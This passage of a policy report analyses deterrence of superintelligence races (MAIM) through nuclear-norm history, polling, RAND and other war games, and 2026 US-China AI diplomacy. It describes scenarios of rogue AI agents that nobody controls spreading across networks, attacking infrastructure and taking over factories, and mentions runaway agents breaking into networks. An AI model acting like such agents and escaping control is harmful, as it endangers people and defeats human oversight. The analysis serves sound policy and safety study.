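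*Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries and found that many supported both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament. It also cites a finding that 65 per cent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the treaty that prohibits them. If 65 per cent favour abolition and 60 per cent would approve of the strike on Iran, at least 25 per cent must do both, though this is only a rough minimum because the figures come from different surveys. These people aren't necessarily confused, since they may want a world without the bomb but want their own country to use it while it exists. Likewise, someone who wants a world without superintelligence could still want their own country to build it first.

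### What a norm about superintelligence would forbid

The nuclear taboo lets a government build thousands of warheads as long as it does not use them. A similar rule for AI would let states build superintelligence but forbid them to use it for conquest. That would not satisfy a rival who expected to be defenceless once superintelligence existed, and it would do nothing about a system that escaped its owner's control. MAIM therefore needs a norm against building superintelligence, or at least against the fastest route to it, and some existing norms do prohibit development as well as use.

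| Norm | What it forbids | What it leaves alone | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear taboo | First use | Possession and planning | No use in war since 1945 |
| Biological weapons | Development, production and possession | Peaceful and protective research | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Human reproductive cloning | Making a cloned child | Cloning animals | No confirmed case |
| Superintelligence (proposed) | Making it, or an intelligence recursion | Less capable AI | No settled norm |

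States banned the use of biological weapons in 1925, and a 1972 convention extended the ban to making and keeping them. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, which was easier for a country with a nuclear arsenal. The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, expanded its programme after signing and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments learned the scale of the programme mostly from defectors, and Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the leak came from a military site.

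The Soviet Union broke the ban on making these weapons for about twenty years. The world could survive this because the cheating did not give the Soviet Union dominance, and American nuclear weapons still deterred it from using what it had made. A ban on superintelligence has much less room for failure, because if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a single violation is enough for one country to become dominant. If five countries could build it and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to the norm for a decade, the chance that all five would do so is only about 59 per cent (0.9 to the power 5).

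The norm against human cloning looks like a more hopeful precedent. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries banned human cloning before anyone had done it. The United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The norm seems to depend heavily on scientists' need for their colleagues' respect and their employers' permission. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke a related norm in 2018 by editing the genes of embryos that became twin girls, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

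As in human cloning, AI researchers care what their colleagues think, and few people have the skill to lead a frontier project. But a cloned child would bring nobody much money or military power. A norm against making something is easiest to keep when hardly anyone wants it, and this is where AI differs most clearly from cloning.

Restraint in making AI would also be hard to see. Everyone knows that no country dropped a nuclear bomb last year, so each year adds to the record that Tannenwald and Paul both consider important. But a government could start a recursion in secret, so years without a known violation might mean either that every country was complying or that one was cheating undetected.

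AI has no natural threshold, but Tannenwald's history suggests that this is a smaller problem than it seems, because campaigners and governments can make a line meaningful by treating it as meaningful. They might choose full automation of AI research, even though that work is automated gradually. The line around nuclear weapons was also partly a choice, since the smallest of them do less damage than a large conventional air raid. That line is easier to maintain, though, because an explosion is either nuclear or not, and outsiders can tell which.

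On Paul's account, states hold back from using nuclear weapons because they will need other states' acceptance afterwards. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might not think it needed that acceptance. Concern for its reputation could still stop it from starting a slow, visible project that might fail, but would do least to stop the bids most likely to succeed. The moral revulsion Tannenwald describes does not depend on whether a bid would succeed. If Paul is right about the nuclear tradition, a norm against bids for superintelligence would therefore have to rely more on moral revulsion than that tradition did.

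### Statements and polls about superintelligence

People have begun to argue for such a norm. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading laboratories did not pause. Two months later hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, that proposed no prohibition but called for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

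The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, came much closer to a ban. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and several leading Chinese scientists, among them the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The campaign against nuclear weapons also drew strength from people who agreed on little else. But the proposed ban is conditional, and a taboo on nuclear use would be much weaker if it lapsed once experts agreed on a safe way to use the bomb.

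The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at about the same time. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted strong regulation. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who oppose superhuman AI altogether and people who would accept it if it were safe, so it is much better evidence of support for caution than for a taboo.

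In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. This is better evidence because respondents had to give something up. Neither result shows what they would choose if slowing down meant that China got there first. Their answers could also change under that condition, since Sagan and Valentino found that majority approval of nuclear use reappeared once respondents had to weigh it against American lives. In an equivalent experiment on AI, researchers would tell people that a Chinese project was six months from superintelligence, vary the chance that an American one would go wrong, and ask whether the president should race, bargain, sabotage or wait.

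Schwartz found that people judged the same strike more harshly when an unfriendly country carried it out, so Americans surveyed about superintelligence might condemn a Chinese bid and tolerate an American one, while Chinese respondents might do the reverse. Such a norm would restrain neither country, because each public would excuse the only government it can influence. It would also make sabotage more popular, since each public would see its own country's attack as protection and the rival's as aggression.

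Chinese opinion is harder to judge. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But people can like everyday AI products and still fear superintelligence, as some Chinese experts do. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Yi Zeng, the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who writes that the hidden danger of human extinction is "growing by the day". Zeng also signed the 2025 statement.

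### A norm without a Hiroshima

By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for the industry to "pace the frontier". People seldom call for restraint that they would have to practise themselves, and the makers of nuclear weapons rarely went so far in public. But a norm of pacing only concerns the speed of AI development. It accepts that development will continue and gives no reason to think that building superintelligence is wrong.

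It was also tied to a national purpose from the start. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American effort to assert technological dominance. American officials in the early 1950s had a similar suspicion about Soviet-backed campaigns to ban the bomb. The nuclear taboo formed anyway, so such suspicion does not necessarily prevent a norm from forming. But the nuclear campaigners had decades, and they asked governments not to use a weapon they already owned and could keep.

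American politicians have mostly resisted. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race to China, and President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy". Since the 1960s, leaders have usually spoken differently about nuclear war. Tannenwald bases her evidence for the nuclear taboo partly on how people talk, and by that standard racing to build the most powerful AI is still respectable, all the more so because of the commercial rewards.

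AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre CISAC, argues that harm from AI will probably resemble the slow, uncertain cascades of a nuclear winter more than a sudden nuclear attack. If so, there may never be a single event to photograph, and people may disagree for years about whether AI caused the damage. Predictions alone can move people, as warnings of nuclear winter did in the 1980s, but by then the public had already seen pictures of burned cities. Runaway AI agents did break into computer networks in 2026, but it's doubtful that such break-ins can create the same kind of revulsion.

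A modest form of restraint could develop without revulsion. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each keep developing AI but reduce its dangers for their own security, whatever the other does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong way to approach Chinese firms and officials. She would start with sharing good cybersecurity practice and keeping AI out of terrorists' hands. This is close to Paul's kind of restraint, in which states are careful because carelessness would harm their own interests. It might well make accidents rarer, but it depends on each government's own estimate of the risk. A government that judged a recursion safe enough, or thought losing the race would be worse, would have no reason left to hold back.

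## War games: what players do when a rival nears AGI

War games imitate some of the conditions of a real crisis, in which leaders argue with their advisers, act on incomplete reports and deal with whatever happens next. Survey respondents, by contrast, answer alone about a scenario that never changes. In a war game, players take the roles of officials or commanders in a crisis that gets worse as the game goes on, sometimes because of what they did. Several recent games have put players in charge of governments during an AI race, so these games are the closest thing to an experiment on AI deterrence.

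### What nuclear games contributed

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a secret game called Proud Prophet, which Thomas Schelling helped to design and which lasted nearly two weeks. The players included the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, who would both have advised the president in a real war. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, the American side launched limited nuclear strikes, hoping to bring the Soviet leaders to negotiate. The Soviet team treated the strikes as an attack on the whole country and retaliated massively, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges. Bracken says the game discredited several ideas that had been popular in Washington, including the early use of nuclear weapons.

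A single game could not show how likely limited strikes were to end in all-out war. Americans played the Soviet leaders, and a different team might have stopped escalating. But the game did show planners a sequence of events that their plans had not allowed for. Schelling had long argued that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him. An opposing player can think of some of them.

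Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, report that a nuclear game called Azure Dragon found a limited nuclear war "could emerge" from intense conventional fighting between the United States and China over Taiwan. Keay and Peters argue for a stronger American nuclear posture in the region, whereas Proud Prophet made officials warier of relying on limited nuclear strikes at all. Both games showed that an outcome was possible, and people can draw opposite policies from that kind of finding.

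We can learn a little more from many games together. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 American games played between 1958 and 1972. He found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. Sagan and Valentino's survey respondents were much more willing to use them. The periods and scenarios differ, but people may hold back more when they have to defend a decision to colleagues.

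A few runs of a war game are weak evidence of how often something would happen. If players never attack in six runs, the true chance of an attack could still be as high as 39 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent standard. With four runs and no attacks, it could be 53 per cent. Even these figures assume that each run is a random draw from the crises that might really occur, which no organiser can ensure. In War on the Rocks, reviewers of war games that claim to be analytic similarly complained that most had too few control runs and did not adequately quantify statistical significance or account for bias.

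Repeating a war game is more useful for discovering moves. A move that players make in one run out of ten has a 47 per cent chance of appearing at least once in six runs, and a 99 per cent chance in 43 runs.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's AI games use a method called "The Day After". According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers originally used it to study nuclear proliferation and later applied it to cyber conflict. In the AI version, 10 to 16 people spend two hours acting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, learn that it has changed, and discuss it again. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.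 RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. RAND announced another game, Breakwater, in April 2026.

The Two Moonshots scenario is the closest to the situation that MAIM addresses. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

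The players had trouble deciding whether either claim was true. They also disagreed about what was holding American companies back. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Some wanted to counter China's progress, while others put more weight on the dangers of AI itself and would have given up some of the American lead to reach an entente with China.

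Predd and colleagues' summary doesn't specify what "countering" China's progress involved. It could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage, so we can't tell from the summary whether players considered an attack. Concern about stability might have held players back, since some of the options for helping American AI could have undermined "strategic and crisis stability" with China. How seriously players took those options depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be.

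Strategic stability and crisis stability are standard terms in nuclear strategy. But RAND wrote the summary, and the players may have expressed the worry differently. National security professionals would probably use nuclear vocabulary anyway, especially in a game whose method began with nuclear problems, so their use of it is weak evidence that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is sound.

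### Robot Insurgency

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of the game, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the fifty participants, seventeen were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The game opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

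In the first turn, players in all four runs asked whether China was behind the attack. If it was, they said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so the players had to know who was responsible before they could choose a response.

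Smith and colleagues record no proposal to disable a Chinese AI project, but the scenario did not include one. The players' reaction to a suspected Chinese attack still matters for MAIM, whose escalation ladder assumes that states can exchange sabotage at the lower levels without starting a war. These players moved straight from a cyberattack to a possible military confrontation over Taiwan, which suggests that a victim may not respond with the same kind of attack. However, they were reacting to deaths and widespread disruption, which are much more provocative than a failed training run, so the game does not show that covert sabotage would bring the same response.

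The players didn't know who had attacked, so they looked for measures that would be useful whoever it was, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also favoured more aggressive action because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. A government whose AI project had just failed for no obvious reason would face both kinds of uncertainty, and the game can't establish which would affect its response more.

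In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They did not know which would work. If some of the agents were running on computers in China, an American attack on them would be hard to distinguish from the sabotage that MAIM envisages. Players in every run also thought cooperation with China would be vital, and wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. The nuclear precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which Schelling was among the first to propose.

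Players also borrowed from deterrence, asking for flexible options to discourage China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was busy. Nobody had a way to deter the AI itself, since it did not communicate and its motives were unknown, and players wanted a better understanding of its psychology.

### Games with a rival at the table

The two RAND games have only an American team, and the organisers decide in advance what everyone else does. Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States as well as technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say that this concern has grown over time.

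This is the most direct support from any of the games for MAIM's prediction that rivals will not simply wait. It also counts against the hope behind MAIM that the threat alone will be enough, because some players in these runs carried it out. The developers' paper draws on facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years, a much longer record than RAND's four or six runs of a scenario. But "sometimes" could mean two games or twenty. The teams also may not have agreed on a ladder of responses beforehand, so the attacks may be better evidence about unregulated competition than about MAIM as its proponents would run it.

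The companies in Intelligence Rising generally raced one another too. They told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it lower priority internally. A government that relied on its own companies' assurances could therefore misjudge the danger at home as well as abroad.

The Hoover Institution at Stanford has also examined how an AI race could shape crises between the United States and China. Hoover describes its October 2025 event as a public panel discussion in which experts on China and crisis simulation talked through plausible scenarios, so there were no players whose decisions could be analysed. Hoover had earlier run a game. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, describes it as a crisis over Taiwan in which people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool. The game was about using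 AI in a crisis, and neither country was on the verge of AGI, so it does not test whether threats against AI projects deter.

### How the games compare with the models

In the RAND model of an AI race, the outcome depends on how much better it is to come first (*A*) than second (*B*) and how much danger racing adds (*c*). The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about roughly the same things.

| What players emphasised | What they favoured | Nearest equivalent in the models |
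|---|---|---|
| The threat from falling behind China | Countering China's progress or speeding up American work | A large gap between *A* and *B* |
| The dangers of AI itself | An entente with China, even at some cost to the American lead | A large *c* |
| A first-mover advantage from AGI | A more aggressive response that bypassed normal procedures | Gains that last, with little time to bargain |

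The model also helps explain why the cautious players wanted an agreement. Even when *c* is large, a player does better by holding back only if the rival holds back too.

The game and the model are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Abraham and colleagues particularly thank Joel Predd, an author of both after-action reports, for his comments on their model. Many of the players in Robot Insurgency were also RAND analysts. Colleagues who think about a problem in the same way tend to see the same considerations in it.

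The RAND games could not test Root's prediction of mutual sabotage because only one side was played. Intelligence Rising fits Fearon's account of a declining state that attacks before it is too late. It fits less well with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a preventive war would more likely be an attempt to keep a monopoly. But Axios does not compare how often leaders and laggards attacked, so the game is weak evidence against that judgement.

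### How far to trust the players

Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, and no Chinese official took part in any of the RAND runs described here. Adding a Chinese team would help, although Americans playing Chinese leaders would still be guessing, as the Soviet team in Proud Prophet was. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three other sessions, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members but did not face a rival state. They first dealt with criminals using a government-backed AI model, then with the release of an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials lost most of their leverage in the second turn.

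The organisers also decide what the AI can do. Smith and colleagues' players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue agents, largely because the scenario had already spread them across the world's networks. A slower or clumsier AI could have led to a much calmer discussion. RAND's researchers say openly that they chose to emphasise loss of control, and Intelligence Rising exists partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Such choices are reasonable for training, but they mean that the players' alarm partly reflects the designers' own.

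The options can steer players just as much. Players in the RAND games discuss courses of action that their fictional staff propose. Someone will probably argue for sabotage if it is on the list, but if it isn't, players may not have time to think of it in a two-hour game. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between runs, which sharpened the discussion but made the runs harder to compare.

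War games also lack real stakes. Players who order an attack don't face its consequences, which could make them bolder than they would be in office. It could also make them more careful, if they want to look responsible in front of former colleagues. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so analysts have no simple way to correct for them.

Some of the players may one day make these decisions in a real crisis. In May 2026, Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, held an AI meeting with RAND that included a "cyber surprise" exercise (Sunnylands, 2026). The guests included senior security officials from six federal agencies and leaders of several AI laboratories. In a crisis, they may think first of the responses they have practised, which is a good reason to practise talking to Beijing as well as acting against it.

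The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) has recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. A version that tested MAIM would need a team for each country. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, the two governments would have published their ladders of responses beforehand, and the organisers would count how often either side attacked. If publishing the ladders cut the share of runs with an attack from 50 to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 58 runs with published ladders and 58 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of games, but RAND has already run hundreds.

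## Official statements and diplomacy

A threat deters only a government that knows about it. Leaders of nuclear states announced how they would respond to an attack, and later set up channels to explain themselves when something went wrong. MAIM's proponents want governments to make similar announcements about AI, but the United States and China have so far talked mainly about preventing accidents and misunderstandings.

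### How nuclear powers made their threats known

On 12 January 1954, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate instantly, by means and at places of its own choosing. The policy, which became known as massive retaliation, was cheaper than matching the communist armies. Dulles deliberately kept the threat vague so that Soviet and Chinese leaders would fear that even a local war might bring a nuclear response. William Kaufmann, who later advised Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, objected that nobody would believe a threat of massive retaliation for a minor attack. Less than four months after the speech, Vietnamese communist forces captured the French fortress of Dien Bien Phu, and the United States did not intervene.

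President Kennedy made a more precise threat during the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962 he said on television that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself and retaliate in full. Precise threats also carry a risk, because a government that specifies what it will defend hints that it may not defend anything else. In January 1950 Dulles's predecessor, Dean Acheson, described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians dispute how much the speech contributed to the invasion.

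States can use declarations to reassure as well as to threaten. On the day of its first test, in October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and this is still its official policy. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, but Russia withdrew it in 1993.

The superpowers also needed a way to talk quickly. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sometimes taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the hotline. During the Middle East war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that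 might set off a nuclear weapon.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, aiming guns at each other and occasionally colliding. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions, stop simulating attacks and meet every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, although in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

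### No declared AI deterrent

No American, Chinese or Russian government appears to have publicly threatened to disable a rival's AI project if it came close to superintelligence. Leaders have instead talked about the advantages of leading in AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan's call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In 2017 President Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. Such remarks give rivals a reason to be afraid, but they don't specify which act would bring an attack or how to avoid one.

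A government could have made a threat privately. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and historians learned of the conversation from files that stayed secret for years. The claim that MAIM already exists by default could also be true without a public threat, since rivals may expect sabotage even if no one announces it. But no government has adopted the recommendation to publish a ladder of responses.

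### Stokes's proposal

The closest thing to a declared AI deterrent comes from a think tank. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends the exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and finally missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option. This order is close to that of the MAIM ladder.

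Stokes wants Washington to work out in advance whether and how it could carry out air strikes, though TechRadar's headline makes his report sound like a call for them. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI. Some of his analysis weakens the case for attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would still have to find valuable tasks it could do at a reasonable cost. He also thinks AGI is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community, and might never be.

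Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive strike would make most sense in the second phase. But he warns that if nobody can observe AGI's arrival, the phases may blur together, and a government would not know when the second phase had begun.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Chinese Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, called the idea "a dangerous delusion" and said that talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later worked in the White House, and suggested that Stokes's ideas could reach government too.

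Neither text is official policy, but each can affect what the other country believes. A Chinese official who thinks American think tanks foreshadow American policy may take the proposal as a threat. It would be a weak deterrent, because it comes without an official red line or any promise to leave China alone if it complies. TechRadar asks whether the same reasoning would justify China bombing American data centres. Under MAIM it would, because the threat has to apply to both countries.

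### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the idea in Washington later that month. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the results differently.

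| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents | The countries can continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, and AI must not carry out major military actions on its own | The countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

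Lonergan quotes both September statements. The Chinese statement refers to continuing a dialogue because Beijing had already announced one after a summit in May. According to CBS News, the White House did not confirm it at the time. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that, after the September meeting, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

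The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, so the dialogue is not necessarily about superintelligence, despite its American name. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports Trump as saying that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without going into a specific definition. They could hardly have agreed on a red line without one.

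The plan for the incident channel was just as vague. The White House gave no opening date and did not say which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

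### Whether the November exchange took place

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, so some exchange took place by the deadline. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the Dialogue. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government seems to have published such methods or a record of a technical meeting.

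The main result was Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general remark by Xi about human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

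This understanding does not limit how powerful an AI either country may build. It also does not protect AI projects from attack, so a president could personally order the bombing of a rival's data centre without violating it.

### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Lonergan argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and nobody will verify or enforce them. She recommends judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other and helping them communicate. By that standard, a communication channel can succeed even if both countries keep developing AI as fast as before.

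The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement worked this way, since neither removed any missiles or ships. Such measures can also become stricter over time. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. An AI channel with no agreed thresholds could therefore be a reasonable start.

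But governments can lie over a channel or refuse to use it. When President Carter protested over the hotline about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, though Soviet soldiers had just killed that government's leader. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China may suspend an AI channel during a quarrel, when it would be most useful.

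AI incidents also differ from naval ones in who notices them first. A naval captain works for the government and can see the other ship, but a runaway AI agent usually belongs to a company. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need a common threshold for when to tell each other, and probably technical staff to run the system.

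The experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds for an alert. Triolo expects one when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but might produce so many alerts that officials stopped paying attention. Chan's threshold might delay the warning until after people had been hurt.

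Neither threshold would cover the event most central to MAIM, an intelligence recursion that goes according to plan. It would not be an accident, so its owner would have nothing to report.

### Why Beijing distrusts calls to slow down

The Chinese government warned in a 2021 position paper, cited by Lonergan, that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. In June 2026, according to CBS News, Xi warned of a "loss of control" of the technology. A month later, he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control.

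China objects to other countries deciding how far it may develop AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. When Anthropic's chief executive called for democracies to keep their lead so that they would have room to slow down, the Chinese Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times treats Stokes's proposal as the extreme form of an existing American policy of containing Chinese technology.

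American officials have given China some grounds for this suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An agreement to slow down equally while these restrictions stayed in place would keep China in second place.

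China might still accept some limits, such as one that let it catch up first, and it would gain if only the leader slowed down. But the United States would have little reason to accept either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on AI cooperation. He thinks the limited September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

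### What talks can add to deterrence

Whether talks can discourage racing depends on what each country would gain by racing alone. Kluth suggests that the United States and China treat AI as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The RAND race model has this form when the danger from racing, *c*, is 30. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, the two choices are worth

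- 60p + 10(1 − p) if it holds back, and
- 50p + 30(1 − p) if it accelerates.

Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Talks that raised each side's confidence from 50 to 70 per cent could therefore stop the race without changing the payoffs. When *c* is only 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so talks would have to change the payoffs or how leaders see them.

Talks can also help a government to explain an accident if it offers evidence as well as a denial. Suppose that China finds an American AI agent in a laboratory's network and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington sent it. A denial alone should not change this estimate. But if an innocent government could always produce convincing logs, and a guilty one could forge them only one time in ten, seeing such logs should lower China's estimate to about four per cent. These logs are sensitive, though, and Triolo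 expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Talks could contribute most to AI deterrence by establishing a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that limited sabotage could show a state that it had crossed one, but telling the state beforehand where the line was would be much safer. The two governments would have to agree on how to define the forbidden work and on what a country could keep doing without fear of attack. They could begin with questions that don't require either to admit to planning sabotage, such as what evidence would convince each that the other had started a recursion.

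Talks could not establish whether a country was respecting the line, because that would require inspection or good intelligence. They also would not solve the commitment problem.
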